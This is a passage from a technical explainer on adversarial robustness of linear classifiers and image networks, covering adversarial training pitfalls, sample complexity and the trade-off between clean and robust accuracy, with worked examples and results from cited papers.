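Another way to train is to alternate between computing the worst perturbations for the current classifier and fitting a new classifier to the perturbed data until it is optimal. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that this procedure may never converge, even for a soft-margin classifier on very simple data.

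They assume that the features are independent within each class, and that feature j has mean μⱼ in the positive class and −μⱼ in the negative one. They call a feature non-robust if |μⱼ| is at most ε. Take a feature with mean 0.01 and a budget of 0.02:

1. The current classifier gives the feature a positive weight, so the attack shifts its mean in the positive class down to −0.01.
2. On the shifted data the feature points the other way, and the new classifier gives it a negative weight.
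3. The attack now shifts the original mean up to 0.03, and the next classifier gives it a positive weight again.

Every non-robust feature flips like this, and if there are enough of them, the classifier relies on them in every round. Minimising the closed-form loss instead puts zero weight on every non-robust feature, because the penalty ε|wⱼ| is at least as large as what the feature can contribute on average.

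The stable outcome of this game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own alone. Balcan and colleagues prove that one exists and that every equilibrium has the same classifier. In the equilibrium they construct, the attacker perturbs the non-robust features less than it could, shifting their means exactly to zero, so these features no longer indicate either class.

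Their artificial test had one feature that matched the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak features with means of ±0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. At ε = 0.02, the alternating method reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Minimising the closed-form loss gave 70% for both.

On the 0s and 1s of MNIST, with perturbations of up to 64/255 per pixel and five gradient steps per round, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 80% with the closed form and 20% with the alternating method. With one gradient step per round, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. This is expected because a single step on freshly perturbed examples is a gradient step on the closed-form loss. Each further step uses perturbations that are no longer the worst case for the updated classifier, and two extra steps already lowered the alternating method's robust accuracy by almost 20 percentage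 points.

For a linear classifier, then, the safe course is to put the formula into the loss and let the software differentiate it.

### Fitting noise-free data too well

Even when all the labels are correct, the robust max-margin classifier can be less robust than a classifier whose training stopped short of it. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) derives exact formulas for the error when n and d grow in proportion. The formulas predict lower robust error with a Euclidean penalty than without one.

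The reason is clearest in linear regression, where the target is a number w⋆·x instead of a class. Let w⋆ have length 1 and split the fitted w into a part along w⋆ and a part at right angles to it. Call A the error in the first part, and B the length of the second, which ought to be zero. For Gaussian inputs the prediction error w·x − w⋆·x has variance A² + B². An attacker who must leave the true value w⋆·x alone can only work through the second part, and adds up to εB to the size of the error. The average squared error after the attack is then

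A² + (1 + ε²)B² + εB√(8(A² + B²)/π).

A and B count equally without an attack, but B counts for more under attack, so it is worth accepting a larger A to get a smaller B.

Suppose there are twice as many features as examples. The shortest w that fits the training data exactly has A = ½ and B = ½. Multiplying this w by 0.8 gives A = 0.6 and B = 0.4. The clean error rises from 0.50 to 0.52, but the robust error at ε = 0.4 falls from 0.77 to 0.73. A ridge penalty, λ||w||², shrinks w in a similar way.

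This argument doesn't apply to classification, because multiplying w by 0.8 leaves every predicted class unchanged, so Donhauser and colleagues treated classification separately. They simulated n = 1,000 training examples with d = 8,000 Gaussian features, where the sign of the first feature alone determined the label, and trained a logistic regression against changes of up to 0.1 per feature. Once they had lowered the ridge penalty enough, the classifier got every perturbed training example right. Lowering it well past that point substantially raised both the clean and the robust error. Running gradient descent for longer without a penalty had the same effect, so early stopping helped too. They showed the benefit of early stopping in simulations and left a proof to future work.

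A training perturbation of 0.1 moves about 8% of these examples across the true boundary, which amounts to giving them wrong labels. To check whether this noise caused the overfitting, the team repeated the experiment with perturbations that leave the first feature unchanged, and the overfitting remained.

Their explanation, which they call a conjecture, is that the penalty keeps the weights sparse. The limit of a very strong penalty supports it. All scores are then close to zero, where the logistic loss is nearly a straight line, and training comes down to maximising

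w·m − ε||w||₁

for a given length of w, where m is the average of yᵢxᵢ. The solution gives feature j a weight proportional to |mⱼ| − ε, with the sign of mⱼ, if that is positive, and no weight otherwise.

In the simulated data, the first feature has an average of about 0.80. The other 7,999 features have averages of about ±0.03 by chance, and only about a dozen exceed 0.1. The term with ε filters out nearly all the useless features, so the resulting w lies about 3 degrees from the true direction and has a clean error of about 2%. Without this term, w is the nearest-centroid direction, which is 74 degrees off and has a clean error of 41%.

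The robust max-margin classifier loses this benefit because it has to give a high score to the worst example, not just the average one. In 8,000 dimensions the examples are nearly orthogonal, so raising all their scores takes small weights on many features, which add up to a large ||w||₁.

Flipping some training labels can even lower the robust error of the unpenalised classifier, because the perturbed data are then no longer separable and the robust max-margin classifier no longer exists. Donhauser and colleagues don't recommend flipping labels, and they found that the best ridge penalty did better at every noise level they tried.

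### Attacks on the informative feature

In that simulation, training put less weight on features that the attacker could exploit and that were useless for classification. If the attacker targets the one useful feature, training puts less weight on it.

In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) study data whose first feature equals r/2 in the positive class and −r/2 in the negative class, while the other d − 1 features are Gaussian noise. The attacker can change only the first feature, by less than r/2, so the true class never changes. A classifier that uses only this feature would make no errors under any such attack. They prove that if the number of training examples n is smaller than d − 1, the robust error of the robust max-margin classifier rises strictly with the perturbation budget used in training.

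With so few examples, the noise features alone can separate the training set. Let g be the margin they achieve, which is roughly √((d − 1)/n) for noise of standard deviation 1. Training with budget ε_train shrinks the margin from the first feature to r/2 − ε_train and leaves g alone. The best combination weights the two sources in proportion to their margins,

(r/2 − ε_train) : g,

so a larger training budget moves weight from the real signal to the noise. Against a test budget ε_test, the robust error is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below

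−(r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test)/g.

Take r = 12, d = 1,000 and n = 50, which makes g about 4.5:

| Training budget | Clean error | Robust error at ε_test = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | practically 0% | 2% |
| 4.5 | 2% | 31% |

Training a classifier against the same attack it faces at test time makes it about fourteen times as likely to fail under that attack. Clarysse and colleagues split the robust error into mistakes on unperturbed inputs and correct answers that the attack can overturn. In their simulations, adversarial training made predictions harder to overturn, but the increase in ordinary mistakes outweighed this gain.

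More data removes the problem, because the noise features can no longer separate the training set and the classifier has to rely on the signal. The same reversal occurred with neural networks on small subsets of CIFAR-10, where the attacker blacked out a 2 × 2 patch of each image. Adversarial training was worse than ordinary training with few images and better with many.

The theorem also covers attacks that limit the sum of absolute changes, since the worst of these concentrates on the feature with the largest weight. It doesn't cover attacks that make small changes to every feature, because these also affect the noise. Whether adversarial training backfires therefore depends on which features the attacker can change. A mask over the object in a photograph is closer to the theorem's model than a faint change to every pixel.

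### How much data robustness takes

Robust classifiers can need far more training data than accurate ones, even if the training method is sound. The standard example comes from Schmidt and colleagues (2018), who studied two Gaussian classes under attacks that limit the largest change to any coordinate. Robust learning in that setting takes more examples than ordinary learning by a factor of order √d, where d is the dimension of the data, as Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri recount in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2021).

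An example that uses the average of yᵢxᵢ as the weight vector shows where the extra demand comes from. Suppose there are d = 10,000 features, each with mean +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and noise with standard deviation 5. The attacker may shift each feature by 0.5.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 99.9% | about 0% |
| 4 | above 99.9% | 29% |
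| 10 | above 99.9% | 99.6% |

Each weight is the true mean plus an estimation error. When the classifier scores a new input, the 10,000 errors largely cancel, so even one training example gives an accurate classifier. But an attacker can change the score by up to ε||w||₁. This norm sums the absolute values of the weights, so the errors accumulate, and only more data makes them smaller.

The classes in this model overlap slightly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead study the case where some hyperplane classifies every possible input correctly even after the worst perturbation of size ε. Their results depend on whether any such hyperplane has a margin larger than ε.

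Suppose the classes are only just far enough apart for a hyperplane to separate them robustly. For every training method and every n, some distribution of this kind leads to an expected robust error of at least order d/n. The hard-margin classifier's clean error on the same distribution is of order 1/n, provided that the margin is a fixed fraction of the data's diameter. With 1,000 features, robustness could thus require on the order of 1,000 times as many examples as accuracy. This is because a robust hyperplane has to fit in the narrow gap between the classes, and only examples near the edge of the gap help locate it. The result holds for every attack norm with p above 1.

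If instead a hyperplane would withstand perturbations of size ε + γ, an algorithm exists whose expected robust error at ε is at most of order

Δ²/(γ²n),

where Δ is the diameter of the data. The number of features has disappeared. With Δ = 10 and γ = 1, 10,000 examples bring the bound to about 1%, up to a constant. With γ = 0.1 the same number of examples guarantees nothing. Dimension can also come back in through Δ, because independent noise in every feature makes the Euclidean diameter grow like √d.

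These results suggest checking whether more data would help before attributing poor robustness to the training method. If robust accuracy on held-out examples keeps rising as the training set grows from a quarter to a half to all of the data, more examples will probably help more than a different loss.

### When to use it instead of a penalty

There is little reason to train adversarially against a Euclidean attack with the same budget on every example. When the budget is below the margin, adversarial training gives the hard-margin hyperplane, and when it is above, the effect is close to that of a penalty on the length of w. The sweep over C produces about the same classifiers with standard software.

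The case for worst-case training over a weight penalty is stronger for largest-coordinate attacks, especially if ε is known from the application. For a sensor with a tolerance of 0.5 degrees, ε is 0.5 degrees, whereas the coefficient of a penalty on the sum of absolute weights has no such units and needs tuning. Worst-case training also allows unequal budgets. If half the training data come from an old instrument with three times the error, the closed-form loss can use a separate εᵢ for each example, which a single penalty on w can't do.

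Even then, Donhauser and colleagues' results support keeping a Euclidean penalty alongside the worst-case loss, and Clarysse and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that the training budget should equal the expected one. One sweep can vary both the budget and the penalty, for instance with five training budgets from zero to the expected ε and nine penalty strengths for each. This gives 45 convex problems, and the signed distances of the held-out examples can be used to find the solution with the highest robust accuracy at the expected ε. The sweep includes a zero budget, which is ordinary penalised training, because it may well give the best result when there are few examples and the attack targets the most informative features.

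## When robustness costs accuracy, and how much

Many of the losses described so far come from having too few training examples. With unlimited data, we would know exactly how each class is distributed. If the most accurate hyperplane still differed from the most robust one, the trade-off would be inherent in the classification task.

### Two Gaussian classes

Let the classes be equally common and Gaussian, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variances of the features and their covariances. By symmetry we can leave out the offset. The label times the score, y(w·x), then has mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw in both classes. The worst perturbation of size ε lowers it by ε||w||_q, and the classifier is still right if the result is positive. Hence

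robust accuracy = Φ((w·μ − ε||w||_q) / √(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Setting ε = 0 gives the clean accuracy, which is highest for w = Σ⁻¹μ. If the features are independent, this weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance.

This example has two independent features. The wide feature has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the narrow feature has class means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Accuracy is highest when each feature's weight is its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1/0.25 = 4 for the wide feature and 0.1/0.0016 = 62.5 for the narrow one. The table compares these weights with smaller weights on the narrow feature, when an adversary can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.2.

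| Weights (wide, narrow) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 62.5), most accurate | 99.93% | 23.9% |
| (4, 20) | 99.7% | 81.4% |
| (4, 8) | 99.1% | 93.1% |
| (4, 2.2), most robust | 98.2% | 95.1% |
| (4, 0), wide feature only | 97.7% | 94.5% |

Without an attack, the narrow feature predicts the class better than the wide feature, because its class means are 2.5 standard deviations from zero, compared with 2 for the wide feature. But a change of 0.2 moves the narrow feature from one class mean to the other.

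The first step away from the most accurate weights lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 points and raises robust accuracy by more than 57 points. This is typical, because clean accuracy is flat at its maximum. A small change to w of size h lowers clean accuracy by an amount of order h², while robust accuracy can rise by an amount of order h. Later steps lose more clean accuracy and gain less robust accuracy, and dropping the narrow feature entirely makes both lower than they are at (4, 2.2).

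In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) recount an earlier proof that hyperplanes are optimal under attack for balanced Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. Therefore, no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can exceed 95.1% at ε = 0.2 on this problem.

### When one hyperplane is best for both

Now let the data have the same standard deviation σ in every direction, and let the attack be Euclidean. If θ is the angle between w and μ, the formula becomes

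Φ((||μ|| cos θ − ε) / σ).

The attack subtracts the same ε whatever the direction of w, so w = μ is best at every budget. An attack still lowers accuracy, but no other hyperplane would be more accurate under attack, so there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

The trade-off can disappear even when the data is not spread equally in every direction. At the most accurate weights, Σw is a multiple of μ. At the most robust ones, Σw is a multiple of μ − εw/||w||. The same w can meet both conditions only if it points along μ, which requires Σμ to be a multiple of μ. For Euclidean attacks on balanced Gaussian classes, the trade-off disappears exactly when the line through the two means is one of the main axes of the data's spread. The example with the wide and narrow features doesn't meet this condition, so the trade-off remains there.

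With other norms, a trade-off can appear even when all features have the same spread. Suppose every feature has a standard deviation of 1, one feature has means of ±2, and a hundred others have means of ±0.2. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.2. The weights with the highest clean accuracy, w = μ, give 99.8% clean and 89.8% robust accuracy. Using only the strong feature lowers clean accuracy to 97.7% but raises robust accuracy to 96.4%. Dobriban and colleagues show that when the attacker can change each feature by up to ε, the best linear classifier uses the means as weights after moving each one towards zero by ε. Features whose means are no larger than ε in absolute value get no weight. Donhauser and colleagues' strongly penalised classifier follows the same rule, but uses averages from the training data instead of the true means.

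### Unequal classes

Return to equal spread and Euclidean attacks, but let a share π of the examples be positive. Taking σ = 1 and ε below ||μ||, Dobriban and colleagues prove that the lowest robust error any classifier can reach belongs to the hyperplane classifier

sign{(1 − ε/||μ||) x·μ − q/2}, where q = ln((1 − π)/π).

This is the most accurate classifier for a problem in which each class mean is shifted by ε towards the other. With balanced classes q is zero, and the shrinking makes no difference. When one class is rarer, the shrinking moves the hyperplane towards that class without changing its direction. This is because classes with closer means overlap more, so an input's features are weaker evidence of its class and the classes' relative frequency should count for more.

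The paper plots the case ||μ|| = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. Working out the formulas gives:

| | Most accurate hyperplane | Most robust hyperplane |
|---|---|---|
| Positive if x·μ exceeds | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Clean accuracy | 88.8% | 86.3% |
| Robust accuracy | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Positives recognised, no attack | 62% | 35% |
| Positives recognised, under attack | 42% | 19% |

A classifier that labels everything negative has a clean and robust accuracy of 80%, which is higher than the robust accuracy of the most accurate hyperplane. The most robust hyperplane also has higher robust accuracy than the most accurate one, but under attack it correctly classifies fewer than half as many positives. If the rare class matters more, as with fraud or malware, the most robust hyperplane is the worse choice of the two here. When classes are unequal in size, it is therefore better to compute robust accuracy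 separately for each.

More data or a more flexible model can't remove this trade-off. For any classifier, linear or not, Dobriban and colleagues construct a hyperplane perpendicular to μ whose clean and robust errors are both no higher. Moving that hyperplane along μ therefore traces out the best attainable pairs of clean and robust accuracy.

With three classes, a classifier that never predicts the smallest class can have a lower robust error than the most accurate classifier. The paper gives an example with three Gaussian classes in a row, where the middle class holds 30% of the data and the outer two hold 35% each.

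### A cap on robust accuracy for every classifier

The best-known argument that the trade-off is inherent comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their data have balanced classes and d + 1 features:

- one strong feature, which equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise;
- d weak features, each Gaussian with mean η in the positive class, mean −η in the negative class and a standard deviation of 1.

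Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% clean accuracy if η is at least 3/√d, as in the earlier example with 10,000 weak features and means of ±0.03. An attacker who can change each feature by 2η can then move the weak features from one class's distribution to the other's, without noticeably changing the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1. The theorem covers every classifier, linear or not. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy at any ε of 2η or more is at most

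δp / (1 − p).

Suppose a positive has a correct strong feature, and an attacker shifts its weak features to the negative distribution. It now looks exactly like an unperturbed negative whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier can't get both right. Such positives make up a share p of their class, while the matching negatives make up only 1 − p of theirs. Each point of clean accuracy given up on the rarer negatives can therefore save up to p/(1 − p) points of robust accuracy on the positives.

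For p = 0.95 the exchange rate is 19 to 1:

| Clean accuracy at least | 99% | 98% | 96% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at most | 19% | 38% | 76% | 95% |

The classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the last column, with 95% on both measures, so the cap can't be lowered there.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training of a soft-margin classifier, with a weight vector of length 1 and unlimited data, gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy if η ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975. Minimising the worst-case loss instead gives clean and robust accuracy of p for any ε below 1. They also trained ordinary linear classifiers on MNIST digits using only the pixels most closely related to the label. Adding less closely related pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

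The conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on the condition ε ≥ 2η. In the example with 10,000 weak features, when ε is 0.01, a third of η, the averaging classifier still has 97.7% robust accuracy, so the conflict almost disappears.

### The distance between the class means

For hyperplanes there is a limit that depends on even less information about the data. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, bound the average Euclidean distance from the inputs to the hyperplane. With balanced classes, no offset and inputs of length at most M,

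average distance ≤ ½||μ₊ − μ₋|| + 2M × clean error.

The first term is the largest possible average signed distance, which the nearest-centroid classifier attains. The average distance here ignores which side of the hyperplane an input lies on, so the distance of a misclassified input counts as positive instead of negative. This adds at most 2M per mistake, which gives the second term. If the class means are close together, every accurate hyperplane must therefore lie close to a typical input, regardless of the training method.

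The error term makes the bound loose in practice. Fawzi and colleagues fitted linear support vector machines to images rescaled to length 1, so M = 1.

| | Digits, 4 against 5 | Photographs, aeroplane against car |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 7.0% | 21.3% |
| Half the distance between class means | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Average distance to the hyperplane | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Average distance to the nearest image of the other class | 0.72 | 0.39 |

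For the photographs, an error of 21.3% adds 0.43 to the bound, which then exceeds the distance to an actual image of the other class. The bound is informative only when the error is very low. The measured distances still support the paper's argument, since both hyperplanes lie about ten times closer to the images than the other class does.

A classifier with a curved boundary did better on the digits, with an error of 0.5% and an average distance of 0.32. On the photographs, the best curved classifier had an average distance of only 0.06. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that classifiers are brittle because they aren't flexible enough for the task.

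They illustrate this with images of a single line. Positive images contain a vertical line and have a small number *a* added to every pixel, while negative images contain a horizontal line and have *a* subtracted. A person would tell the classes apart by the line's direction, but a hyperplane can separate them only by their slight difference in brightness.

With 2 × 2 pixels and a = 0.05, there are four images. Half the distance between the class means is 0.1, so if a hyperplane classifies every image correctly, the four distances to it add up to at most 0.4. At most one image can then be safe at a Euclidean budget of 0.3. A different hyperplane ignores brightness and tests whether the left column's total exceeds the right column's by more than 1, which is true only of the image with a line on the left. This hyperplane misclassifies the other vertical line but classifies the remaining three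 images correctly, each at a distance of 0.5.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperplane using total brightness | 100% | 0% |
| Hyperplane picking out the left-hand line | 75% | 75% |
| Curved classifier using the line's direction | 100% | 100% |

The curved classifier multiplies two pixel differences, top left minus bottom right and bottom left minus top right. The product is positive for both vertical lines and negative for both horizontal ones, and every image is 0.71 from the boundary. The severe trade-off on these four images therefore comes from using hyperplanes and isn't inherent to the problem.

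### The case that the trade-off is avoidable

If small changes to an image never turn a cat into a dog, some rule can classify both the original and the altered image correctly. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) based a theorem and a measurement on this intuition in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. In each of four image collections, they searched for the closest pair of images with different labels, measuring distance by the largest change to any pixel value.

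| Data set | Usual ε | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet, larger photographs | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is more than twice the usual ε. The figures exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, such as three of the 73,257 house-number images in the training set.

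According to the theorem, if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has 100% robust accuracy for perturbations smaller than r. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. An input that has moved by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from any other. In the data of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the classes overlap, and the attack is at least as large as the distance between the weak features' means. Yang and colleagues argue that neither is true of real images at the usual perturbation budgets. They also cite other researchers' calculations that the lowest possible robust error on standard image data sets is zero at typical budgets.

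Separation between the classes in a sample doesn't prove that the classes themselves are separated. If we draw 60,000 images of 3,072 values, each uniformly random between 0 and 1, and label them by coin toss, any two will almost certainly differ by more than 0.85 in some value. The labelled groups will look widely separated, yet no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy on new images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. Much of the argument therefore depends on assuming that the separation is real for photographs, which is reasonable because people agree on most of the labels and small changes don't confuse them.

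*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that we may be unable to learn a robust and accurate classifier even when one exists and ordinary training generalises well.

Yang and colleagues' own experiments suggest that generalisation is the obstacle. An adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 93% on the training images and 44% on the test images. They then combined dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, with a training method called TRADES. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, which is based on splitting the robust error into clean error and overturned answers. On the house numbers, adding dropout to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network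 with dropout had a clean accuracy of 96.7%, so part of the gap in clean accuracy remained.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2020) shows how limited data alone can cause a trade-off. It studies linear regression where the true linear rule predicts every target exactly, with or without perturbation. Training picks the shortest weight vector that fits the data.

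Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 2) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with target 2. The shortest fit is (0, 0, 2). Only its first weight is wrong, so if the first feature has variance 1, the average squared error is 1. Adding the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct target of 1, changes the shortest fit to (½, ½, 2). If the second feature has variance 10, the error is now ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 10 = 2.75. The extra example is correct, but it nearly triples the error because fitting it puts weight on a useless feature that varies a lot.

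Raghunathan and colleagues prove that extra examples can't raise the error if the features are uncorrelated with equal variances, or if the training inputs, including the extra ones, span the whole space. With enough varied data, the inputs do span the space and the trade-off disappears.

Their remedy, robust self-training, also uses unlabelled inputs. It first fits an ordinary model, then trains a robust one whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs must stay close to the ordinary model's. They prove that, in their regression setting, this achieves the best possible robust error without raising the clean error above the ordinary model's. On CIFAR-10, with extra unlabelled photographs, it had lower clean and robust error than plain adversarial training at every training-set size they tried.

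### Three assumptions behind the dispute

The theorems don't contradict one another, because they make different assumptions.

| Work | Boundaries allowed | Data | Do perturbations keep the most likely label? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | Any | Unlimited | No | Very accurate classifiers are brittle |
| Dobriban and colleagues, equal spread, Euclidean attack | Any | Unlimited | Not always | Trade-off only with unequal classes |
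| Fawzi and colleagues, line images | Linear | Unlimited | Yes | Accurate hyperplanes are brittle |
| Yang and colleagues | Any | Unlimited | Yes | An accurate and robust classifier exists |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Linear regression | Limited | Yes | Robust training can raise clean error |

Whether an attack changes the correct label depends on what defines the label. In Tsipras and colleagues' data, an attacked positive with a correct strong feature is more likely to be a negative, judging by its features alone. Someone who knew both distributions would call it negative, so one could say that the attack has changed the correct label. In security, the label describes the object itself, not its features. A malicious app stays malicious after its author adds harmless-looking code, and a detector that misses it has failed, so the cap on robust accuracy is a real limit. For photographs,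 the label depends on what a person sees, and Yang and colleagues' assumption fits better.

A data set can have a robust, accurate curved classifier without having a robust, accurate linear one. The line images comfortably meet Yang and colleagues' conditions, because a vertical and a horizontal line always differ by more than 1 in some pixel. But as a shrinks, the best accurate hyperplane moves arbitrarily close to the images. Linear classifiers can therefore face a trade-off even with unlimited data and unchanged labels.

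The evidence on how sample size affects the trade-off is mixed. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew, which suggests that it might vanish with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues found almost the reverse, most clearly on MNIST, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few examples but reduced it with the full data set. The gap may open and then close as data accumulate, but neither experiment can show how large it would be with unlimited data.

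The same three assumptions help to diagnose a trade-off in a particular data set. The first test is to repeat the sweep over penalties and training budgets on growing shares of the data. If the loss of clean accuracy keeps shrinking, limited data explain at least part of it. If the loss has levelled off, the next test is to fit a curved classifier to the same features. If clean and robust accuracy both clearly improve, the hyperplane is the constraint. If neither more data nor a curved classifier helps, the classes probably overlap once an attacker can move the inputs, and the remaining options are features that are harder to change or a lower target for robustness. Overlap is the least certain of these conclusions, because a better training method might still find a better classifier.

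### Deep networks on image benchmarks

Most measurements of the trade-off come from deep networks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The last column gives the average difference in clean accuracy between all the robust models on each benchmark and ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

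| Benchmark and budget | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, robust | Best ordinary model, clean | Average gap, similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

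Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model overstates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the ordinary model usually has a different design and may have had more training data. The last column gives a fairer comparison, but about half of its entries use a related design because no figure existed for the exact one. Among exact matches, the average gaps range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. The newest robust model here dates from 2024, so these results may not be the current records.

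The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models on ImageNet has narrowed. The average for new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best ordinary model improved from 87.5% to 91.0%. The difference fell from about 25 points to about 14, which means much of the earlier gap can't have been inherent.

Newer measurements also include cases where clean and robust accuracy improve together. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested robust ImageNet models on 1,000 images with perturbations of size 4/255. Two of the models are versions of Swin-B, a network with 88 million parameters. One has 75.3% clean and 38.8% robust accuracy, and the other has 79.1% and 53.1%. *Robust Alignment* (2026) proposes a training method and reports that it raises both accuracies over standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100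 and a reduced version of ImageNet, although clean accuracy drops by 1.41% in one comparison.

When one model is both more accurate and more robust than another, the weaker model wasn't at the limit of what is possible. Differences between networks therefore show how good current designs and training methods are, but give only indirect evidence of whether a limit exists. The robust accuracies are also upper estimates, since a stronger attack might cause more errors.

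These figures don't apply to linear classifiers. A network can base its answer on the shape of an object, much as the curved classifier uses the direction of a line, and no hyperplane on raw pixels can do that. The network may therefore lose far less accuracy than a hyperplane when both are made robust on the same images. On other data, such as balanced Gaussian classes of equal spread under Euclidean attack, the hyperplane may lose no accuracy. The last layer of many networks is a linear classifier, but its inputs are features that the earlier layers compute. A change of 4/255 per pixel value can change those features a lot, so a wide margin in the last layer doesn't guarantee robustness to changes in the image.
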